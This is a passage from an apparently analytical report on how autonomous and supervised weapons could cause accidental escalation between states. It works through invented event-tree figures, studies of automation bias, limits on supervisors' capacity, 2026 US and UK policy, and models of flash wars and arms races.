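Because the organisers scripted the misfire, the game provides no evidence of how often a real system would misfire, or that human approval would fail to prevent it. It also does not measure whether the victim would retaliate, since the players always represented the state whose weapon had fired. It comes closest to testing the final step before war, when leaders try to stop the exchanges, but it records only the players' intentions after a single round.

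In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, 94% of teams that chose an aggressive option in the first round also chose one in the second, as did 65% of teams that had first chosen a de-escalatory option. Neither figure is close to a probability of war, because the researchers counted foreign intelligence gathering and deterrence as aggressive.

One result that bears on the doctrine is that the system's stated accuracy had no statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended, though with only 48 teams, a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, accuracy ought to matter a lot when a ship faces hundreds of encounters. If a system assesses 300 of them and is right 99% of the time, independently in each case, it will make about three mistakes, with a 95% chance of at least one. At 95% accuracy, it will make about 15. Some of those would be missed threats, and not every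 false alarm would lead to a shot, but a single mistaken shot by the carrier group could be enough to cause escalation.

The earlier illustration can show how much the setting matters. The values below are again invented, and the probabilities of a misreading and of leaders' failure both remain 0.1.

| Setting | Incidents a year | Armed response | Reply | War, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier illustration | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
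| Automatic fire around a remote base, drones and missiles only | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Automatic fire around a remote base, crewed targets too | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Automatic fire in a crowded strait, crewed targets too | 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21% |

All three automatic systems are defensive. Allowing the system in the strait to fire only at drones and missiles would lower its annual risk from 21% to 7.7%, if its software could reliably tell them from crewed aircraft. The Patriot software could not make that distinction in either shooting.

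Advance warning might reduce the number of incidents. Keating recounts a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system that automatically fires at any ship that crosses the line. Soviet captains would have had strong reason to stay away. But Kennedy would have been unable to let a particular ship through, and a captain with a broken radio could have started a war.

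Governments seem to recognise the danger. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects American leaders to avoid fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, except for uses such as intelligence gathering and smart mines. But that prediction was made in peacetime and may not hold during a large attack on a carrier, when automatic fire would be most useful.

### Checking a defensive-only promise

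A rival will want proof that a defensive system can't be converted for attack, and software makes this hard to provide. The US Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since 1991. New missiles and software changed the system's role, but the launchers looked much the same.

The American missile-defence site in Romania led to a long dispute of this kind. The site uses the same type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. Russia complained that the site could attack it, and the United States answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment. In early 2022 American officials offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that the site held no Tomahawks. The offer covered missiles, which an inspector can see, but not the launcher's software.

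Inspectors could partly verify software by examining one version and recording its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. At a later visit, they could confirm from a matching hash that the approved version was still installed, provided that they trusted the computer reporting it, but the owner could install a different version after they left. The owner would also resist the first examination, because an enemy that knew how the software recognised threats could design a missile to evade it.

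A promise is therefore easier to verify if it rests on things that take months to change. Short-range interceptors in fixed positions far from a border can't do much harm to a neighbour, whatever software they run. Limits on the number and range of missiles would also reduce the threat to second-strike forces. None of these measures would show whether a human must approve each shot.

Records could still help after an accident. The British inquiry into the Tornado had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both countries' personnel. If rivals agreed in advance to exchange sealed logs from their air defences, a government that lost an aircraft would have better evidence of whether the shot was a mistake than the other side's apology. Armed forces would be reluctant to give such data to an enemy, so an exchange may be realistic only for a few systems near a disputed border.

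### Automated defence in late 2026

Cheap drones are pushing armed forces to approve defences faster and use them over wider areas. American guidance signed in December 2025 removed limits that had confined counter-drone action at domestic bases to the base's boundary. Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, writes that commanders can now act across a broader protective area. The guidance concerns commanders' authority rather than autonomous fire, but it weakens the assumption that a defence covers a small, fixed space.

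Hegseth issued further orders in September and November 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the November memo tells officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". As Vincent describes it, the memo speeds up buying and fielding but gives no new permission for weapons to fire by themselves. The official release on the September memo, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the rules for operational use have not changed.

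The orders could still affect the risk of a misreading. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which makes approval the easier choice. The services also cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The risk then depends heavily on whether officials count a software update or a move to busier airspace as a material change. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles led to deaths when the army used them in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

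Better defences also change what attackers build. The Belfer Center notes that jamming and false navigation signals have made drones less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024, and expects such countermeasures to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent. A drone that needs no link to an operator is harder to jam. A state that deploys only defences may therefore give its rivals a reason to make their strike drones fully autonomous.

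## Judging supervised autonomy

Supervised autonomy appeals to governments that want the speed of automation without giving up control, because a human watches the weapon and can stop it. It lowers the risk of war only if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it, decide to intervene, and get a stop order to the weapon before the effect is irreversible. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers the last 1.5 km to its target in 30 seconds. If a problem arises at that distance, a supervisor who needs more than 30 seconds to complete these steps can't prevent the strike.

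### Which steps a supervisor can change

In the event tree, supervision mainly affects *r*, the probability of an armed response after a misreading:

*r* = *r*₀ × (1 − *s* × *q* × *w*)

Here *r*₀ is the probability that the system would fire if nobody were watching, *s* is the share of its mistakes that a supervisor looks at, *q* is the probability that the supervisor then recognises the mistake and orders a stop, and *w* is the probability that the order takes effect in time. If *s*, *q* or *w* is zero, supervision has no effect. Jamming that cuts the link to the weapon reduces *w* to zero. If the supervisor has only the faulty data that caused the software's mistake, *q* may be close to zero.

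Supervision also does nothing when the supervisor approves of the weapon's action. If a border battery is authorised to shoot down a neighbour's drone, a supervisor who knows this will let it fire. Supervision therefore protects better against accidental escalation than against inadvertent escalation.

A supervisor with authority to halt a whole fleet could also help leaders stop the exchanges later on. It is less certain how supervision would affect the rival's response. If a state has promised that a human supervises every attack, its rival has more reason to treat a mistaken shot as deliberate and less reason to believe an apology that blames the software. Leaders who trust their supervisors may also send armed drones closer to the rival, which would raise the number of incidents.

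### How many alerts a team can check

Suppose that a group of autonomous weapons sends its supervisors 100 alerts a minute, each for a target that a weapon will attack unless someone objects. Three supervisors who need 10 seconds for each review can check 18 alerts a minute, so 82% go unreviewed. To check them all, the state would need 17 supervisors, or the three would have to finish each review in 1.8 seconds.

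A team can fall behind even when it has enough capacity on average, because alerts bunch together. Suppose that only 15 alerts arrive each minute, at random times, and that review times follow an exponential distribution with the same 10-second average. A standard queueing formula gives a 70% chance that an alert has to wait. The chance that it waits longer than *t* minutes is 0.70 × e^(−3*t*), where 3 is the team's spare capacity per minute. About 26% of alerts would wait more than 20 seconds. With an average review, those alerts would take more than 30 seconds in total, too late to stop the drone described above.

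Software can rank the alerts so that supervisors see the most doubtful ones first. If five of the 100 alerts are mistakes and four of those are among the 18 that supervisors check, *s* is 0.8 instead of 0.18. But ranking helps only with mistakes that the software scores as uncertain, because those with high confidence scores go to the bottom of the list.

The next table shows how this affects the risk of war. It assumes that there are 20 incidents a year, that an unsupervised system fires after 80% of misreadings, that supervisors recognise 70% of the mistakes they see, and that 90% of stop orders work. The other steps have the same values as in the earlier illustrations of a quiet year and a crisis year.

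| Share of mistakes that supervisors see | Armed response | War, per quiet year | War, per crisis year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 4.7% | 25% |
| 18% | 0.71 | 4.2% | 23% |
| All | 0.30 | 1.8% | 10% |

Alerts probably come fastest in a crisis, so the same team may see every mistake in a quiet year but only 18% of them in a crisis year. The annual risk would then rise from 1.8% to 23%, whereas a team large enough to keep up would limit it to 10%. A peacetime exercise would not reveal the problem unless it reproduced the number of alerts expected in a crisis.

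### Whether supervisors catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject software's advice even when there is good evidence that it is reliable. The crew of the *Vincennes* showed algorithm aversion when they disregarded correct data from their own combat system.

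*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice in a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

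Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who had got every practice question wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

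These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so none of them is a rate of automation bias. On average, participants got only 53% of the practice questions right, hardly better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined responses to good and bad advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed a wrong suggestion 3.9% of the time, while civilians did so 9.0% of the time.

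Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences. An analyst estimating *q* should use these higher figures, since *q* concerns only cases where the system is wrong.

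The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be a serious problem if accurate, but the figure seems too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the text describes a filter for disagreement. A cadet who started with the correct answer and kept it when the AI agreed would then be counted as having rejected correct advice.

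The results allow a rough estimate of *q*. Cadets got 77% of the practice questions right. If they did equally well in the test, and wrong advice then misled them in 8% of rounds, they would have ended up with the right answer 69% of the time when the AI was wrong, which is close to the value used in the table above. The same calculation gives 34% for the civilians. On these figures, most of the cadets' failures came from not recognising the aircraft rather than from trusting the AI. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the practice questions had no time limit and showed all of the aircraft's features.

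Real supervisors could do considerably worse than the cadets for other reasons:

- The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's. A supervisor usually starts from the system's classification.
- The experiment did not test failures to act when no alarm sounds. These matter most for a human on the loop, since the weapon fires if the supervisor does nothing.
- The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, while a weapon in service should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate.

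On the other hand, a trained crew may have more than ten seconds and several sources of information.

It is also unclear whether West Point's training explains the cadets' better results. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues think the difference in timing matters little but acknowledge that they cannot prove training produced the better results.

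The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when their adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when the adviser was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the response to testing as sensible trust. But the description was unrelated to the adviser's actual accuracy in the experiment, so the result also shows how an exaggerated test report could make supervisors less careful.

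Supervisors may also become less skilled as they rely on the software. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research suggesting that people who use AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. If this applies to recognising aircraft, *q* could fall over the years even if the weapon never changes, because *q* depends mostly on how well the supervisor recognises them.

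These experiments tested a single classification rather than a crisis between states. The Futures Lab at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, ran crisis simulations in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national-security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the designers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The games can therefore help show how a rival's automation affects a crisis, but they don't measure whether officers follow advice from their own software.

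### Stopping a shot or limiting the mission

Some analysts think human supervision will become nominal as weapons get faster and more numerous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that humans cannot keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions that large unmanned forces will require. In Ukraine, one strike by a small piloted drone can now occupy three to six people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A state that wants many more drones without many more soldiers has to have each person supervise more drones.

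Targeting staffs have already shrunk in this way. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Kahn and colleagues, the earlier cell needed more than 2,000 people and the newer one 20. If both handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer cell was responsible for about a hundred times as many targets as each person in the earlier one.

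A strike on an elementary school in Minab during the American war with Iran may show how human review can fail. The school was beside a naval base, and the strike killed an estimated 120 children. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports allegations that the strike relied on outdated data, that an algorithm identified the target, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. If these are correct, more time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check newer information. According to NDTV, some targeting experts suggest having software compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to check. This would raise *q* in the formula by giving the supervisor evidence that the original system lacked.

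Defenders of greater autonomy reply that stopping individual shots is only one way to exercise human judgement. A commander can decide beforehand where and for how long a weapon may operate, which targets it may attack and under what conditions it may fire. These limits still apply if the communications link fails, and they can matter more than any later review. Israel's Lavender software identified suspected combatants in Gaza, and early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to check each one. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a permissive threshold could lead to many deaths even when every operator followed the rules.

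Limits on area and time can greatly reduce mistakes. If the objects a weapon could mistake for targets appear evenly across the area and over time, confining its search to 100 square kilometres for half an hour, instead of 1,000 square kilometres for three hours, would cut the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 60. By comparison, the three overloaded supervisors in the capacity example reduced the probability of an armed response by only 11%.

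The rule for permission to fire matters just as much. In that example, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor objects, so it goes ahead with the 82% of attacks that nobody reviews. If it needed approval for each shot, it would hold fire in those cases. With the same three supervisors, still missing 30% of the mistakes they see, the probability of an armed response would fall from 0.71 to about 0.04. However, the weapon would also hold fire against 82% of real attackers. A state might accept that for strike drones, which can often wait, but not for the guns protecting a ship.

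Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A weapon needs only a clock to keep to a time limit. An area limit depends on navigation, which an enemy can jam or spoof. A limit on target types depends on the same recognition software whose mistakes the limit is supposed to prevent.

Decisions made in advance can also become wrong as events change, as Kennedy's did when a U-2 was shot down in 1962. He could have changed his mind if a weapon had needed his approval to strike, but not if it had been limited only by area or time. This is the best argument for letting a human intervene during the mission. Strict limits make intervention more practical because they reduce the number of alerts each supervisor must check. A state that expands its weapons' missions while cutting its supervisory staff loses the protection of both the limits and the supervisors.

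### Policy in late 2026

The United States is preparing for weapons that rely less on human approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The document has not been released, but according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems, in which a human initiates them. The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

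The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorize any weapon to fire. The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and says that automation does not replace human thinking. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of the AI targeting software now in use, but the new chapter describes a different arrangement for the future.

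Rules for these future systems should come from an updated Directive 3000.09. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The department could have changed the policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

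CSIS wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. Supervisors would then have to watch that software too. If the definition covered only the drone or missile, a military could supervise each drone carefully while nobody checked the software directing all of them. A single mistake in that software could affect hundreds of weapons at once.

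The Pentagon is expanding the organisation that will field these systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). More autonomous weapons would require more supervisors, tighter limits on missions, or both.

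In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous systems to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the draft would also prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the bill broadly supports the military's use of autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

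The Senate draft includes large parts of a separate bill, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill would require supervision and a way to intervene "when appropriate given system design", and only as far as practicable. This wording leaves a lot open, since the developer of a drone with no communications link could argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. The bill is stricter about testing. A weapon that can attack without supervision would need a certificate from the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, with new tests after a significant software update or a change in operating environment. Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut the budget of the tester's office by two thirds.

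Both texts would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Under Kelly's bill, that record would include cases in which a system chose the wrong target but did not attack. An analyst could use it to count how often supervisors caught mistakes, instead of estimating *q* from an experiment with cadets. Outside researchers might never see the figures, since the bill's regular briefings to Congress about the record would be classified.

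None of these provisions had become law by October 2026, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the content of the final defence act as undecided. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text, and only the Senate draft contained the more detailed requirements.

In June 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". The government that took office later that year has signed agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States, and Britain's defence investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. It is not clear whether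 ministers will change the rule. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

The official's argument does not show that British weapons would make fewer mistakes without human control. If a rival does not supervise its weapons, the main concern is that faster enemy weapons could leave British supervisors less time to catch mistakes by their own weapons.

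## Judging competitive deployment

When rival states race to field autonomous strike systems, the danger is greater than the sum of the two sides' own errors.

The earlier illustration shows why. With 20 incidents a year, the annual risk of war was 1.2%. If one state automates its fire, so that the probability of an armed response rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the risk rises to 4.7%. If instead only the other state automates its replies, so that the probability of a reply rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the risk rises to 3.2%. If both states automate, the risk rises to 12%. This is more than the 6.7% obtained by adding the two separate increases to the original figure, because the probabilities multiply, and a government that studies only its own weapons will miss this effect.

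### The pressure for speed

A radio link can delay a weapon's response by up to a few seconds, and an operator who stops to think may add minutes. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that a weapon free of both delays has a clear advantage over a remotely controlled one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) similarly describes how humans in or on the loop risk becoming liabilities as reaction times shrink.

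Suppose removing the human operator saves ten seconds. The first state to remove its operators gains a ten-second advantage, which disappears once its rival does the same. Both states have then lost the people who might have caught a mistake, and neither can restore them without falling ten seconds behind. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than human reactions. He added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

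CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that competition could also cause a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each state fields poorly tested systems for fear that others will do so first. Competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany moved money from proven weapons to jets, ballistic missiles and helicopters that matured only after the war. CNAS also considers talk of an AI arms race overblown, since military spending on AI was still modest in 2021. However, officials may cut testing short because they believe a rival is doing so, whatever the rival spends.

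Speed can also make a crisis more dangerous before anyone fires. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird argues that a state expecting an attack at machine speed has a reason to strike first, and that a state losing at that speed may turn to nuclear weapons. He imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030, in which NATO swarms attack Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force. Moscow could think its nuclear forces were the target, because they depend on the same networks.

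### Systems that have never met

A state can test its swarm against a copy of that swarm or a guess at the enemy's, but not against the enemy's real software, which is secret and may change overnight. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the interaction of two fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable.

A simple model shows how two systems that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. Let *a* be the average number of shots that one side fires for each shot it receives, and *b* the corresponding average for its rival. Each time fire goes back and forth, it multiplies the number of shots by *a* × *b*. The exchange dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

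If each state's weapons fire 0.8 shots for every shot they receive, the product is 0.64 and the shooting soon stops. If the rival's weapons fire 1.5 shots instead, the product is 1.2 and the exchange grows, even though the first state's weapons still fire less than they receive. The first state's own tests would look reassuring because they would show only the 0.8.

Two booksellers' pricing programs behaved this way in 2011. Altmann and Sauer recall that the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million within weeks. The biologist Michael Eisen, who tracked the prices, worked out that one program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27% each round, so a $100 book would reach $23.7 million after about 52 rounds. Both programs followed their rules, and the price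 kept rising until one of the sellers intervened.

The number of untested combinations also grows quickly as more states deploy systems. Two states form one pair, five form ten and ten form 45. Many of those pairs will never face each other, but each new type of system could interact with every system already in the area.

### A flash war, exchange by exchange

In an invented example, states A and B each keep 100 armed drones over a strait. A also has a frigate there, about 50 kilometres from B's coastal missile battery. Both states let their weapons return fire without approval.

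| Time | What happens | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One of A's drones mistakes sun glint for a missile launch, and A's swarm scatters | A sensor error |
| 2 seconds | Some of A's drones turn towards B's, which shoot down two of them | B allows fire at drones that appear to be attacking |
| 5 seconds | A's swarm destroys three of B's drones | A allows return fire |
| 10 to 60 seconds | Both sides lose dozens of drones | Each reply is larger than the last |
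| 70 seconds | A's drones strike the coastal radar that is guiding B's, killing six soldiers | A allows attacks on sensors that guide enemy fire |
| 90 seconds | B's battery fires missiles at A's frigate | B's standing orders protect the coast |
| 2 minutes | B's commander orders the drones to hold fire, and A's drones press forward | A's software treats a lull as an opportunity |
| 5 minutes | The missiles have reached the frigate, and both leaders receive a first report | The weapons acted before the report arrived |

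Only the first event is a malfunction. After that, both sides' weapons do what their owners allowed. The lull at two minutes illustrates one of Laird's concerns. A human might recognise a pause as an offer to stop, but software programmed to take every tactical opportunity would attack.

Response time matters because the growth compounds. Suppose every shot draws 1.5 shots in reply, whichever side fires it. After half a minute, the two sides will have fired about eight shots if replies take ten seconds, but about 171 if replies take three. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to intervene could therefore stop a skirmish when replies take ten seconds, but would be too late for most of the battle when they take three.

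Even so, the example has not reached the usual threshold for a war, which is 1,000 deaths. Six soldiers and perhaps some of the frigate's crew are dead. What happens next depends on leaders who have just learned of those deaths and don't yet know what caused them.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Writers on flash wars often compare them to the "flash crash", when American share indexes fell by a further 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the crash began when an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's selling rate was set at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

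High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but hardly increased their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Then the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and buyers returned. (Some researchers dispute how much the fund's program contributed, and prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on a London trader's fake orders.)

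The comparison holds for the feedback. The fund's program treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, although much of that volume came from other programs trading the same contracts among themselves. In the strait, B's software similarly treats an evasive turn as an attack, and each side then fires in response to the other's fire.

The comparison with the flash crash fails when it comes to how the crash ended. The Chicago exchange could halt all trading in the contract at once, under rules that traders had already accepted, and stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority. If one state pauses its weapons, its opponent's may keep firing, and no one can undo a missile strike.

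But armed forces also have physical limits that markets lack. A missile can be used only once, while traders can resell the same contract many times. If each of the 200 drones carries one shot, an exchange that grows by half each round uses them all up in the eleventh round. Distance also slows the fighting. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, so the exchange runs at machine speed only between weapons already close together. A weapon without standing permission to fire can't join the exchange until a human gives the order.

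An analyst can therefore estimate a rough upper limit on escalation in the first few minutes by counting the weapons that are loaded, in range and authorised to fire. For drones over open water, that limit may be low, but it is much higher if the drones share targeting data with missile batteries that have standing orders, as in the example. Governments can also raise the limit in a crisis by moving drones forward or widening their permission to fire. Running out of ammunition doesn't always calm a crisis, since a state that has lost its drones may fear that it will lose its other forces next.

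### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) used a wargame to test whether fast decisions lead to fast escalation. The game was set in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in the region, and every side had AI and autonomous systems.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalls that the game's designers had wondered whether machines might destroy only each other while nobody cared. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died. She describes the first deaths as a turning point: "It was a different game after that." The machines also escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND attributes the game's inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems.

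The players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had. This could be dangerous in a real crisis because a rival can't directly see a software setting the way it can see a fleet leave port. The rival may miss the signal, even though the state that sent it has given up some control over its weapons.

The game shows that escalation of this kind can happen with experienced designers and human players, and it helped identify rules that need attention before a crisis. But one case of escalation in one game gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the underlying rate. There was also no matching game with crewed forces, so the same players might have escalated without autonomous weapons. CSIS ran its 2023 crisis games as a randomised trial, which allows better comparisons, but it did not vary the speed of the players' own weapons.

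### A model of racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models the temptation to neglect safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

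A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. More safety makes a team's own victory more valuable but less likely. The balance depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
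- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
- If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team can afford *s* = its lead over the second team, divided by *e*. With any more safety, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and winning.

In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

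| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals make disaster more likely in every row, and so does more enmity. Raising *e* to 1 increases the risks in the first row to 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that information increases the danger. In this example, most of that increase comes from teams learning their own capability. When they also learn their rivals' capability, the risk falls slightly, because a team that is far ahead knows it can be careful and still stay ahead.

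Autonomous weapons fit the model only in part, because it has one race, one winner and a disaster that harms everyone equally. Several states can field drones at once, and a drone that attacks the wrong target may well hit its owner's troops first, which gives the owner a reason to fix or withdraw it. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) say that even AI in general is not a race with a finish line, and that calling it one may increase the danger. The model helps explain why rivals might test too little, but its percentages should not go into an event tree.

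### Whether fear of losing control restrains deployment

Armed forces have good reasons of their own to resist this pressure. Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that they want weapons that work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, accept that the danger of machines destroying friendly forces at high speed encourages militaries to keep humans involved.

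Horowitz expects this caution to vary over time. People may trust a new technology too much at first and too little after accidents, but with experience their expectations should come to match its performance. The first period is the most dangerous, because people are enthusiastic enough to deploy software that is still unreliable. He also expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. Autocrats may take more, since machines reduce their dependence on soldiers who might turn against them.

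His argument mainly concerns nuclear forces, where one mistake could kill millions. Militaries would probably be less cautious with a cheap drone. CNAS notes that militaries treat accidents as a routine part of operations and even training, and arguably put keeping up with their adversaries ahead of safety.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to both views. Russia's V2U drone reportedly needs no operator, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build more drones like it. But much of the new autonomy still begins with a human choice. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which keep a drone on a target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times to coordinate small groups of drones, with a human still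 deciding whether to attack.

China's public record looks more cautious, though it is thin. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of AI-enabled systems with publicly documented capabilities from 2019 to 2024. All four Russian systems on the list were in use, as was the one Ukrainian system. The three Chinese systems, a drone carrier, a patrol ship and a command-support model, had only been demonstrated. In September 2025 China also displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and naval drones at a military parade in Beijing. The contrast with Russia could reflect restraint, but could equally reflect secrecy or the fact that China was not at war.

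No public evidence shows a runaway exchange between autonomous weapons in Ukraine. This absence is weak evidence against flash wars between states at peace, because the two armies in Ukraine were already fighting and one more mistaken shot could not start a war between them. Many of their drones also fly one way and explode, so they can't return fire.

Success in Ukraine could mislead other governments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in East Asia. An error rate measured near Kharkiv is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a system is to misread a situation in the Taiwan Strait. They also argue that uncertainty intensifies the competition, because policymakers may overestimate a rival's systems to avoid investing too little in their own.

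### What agreements could change

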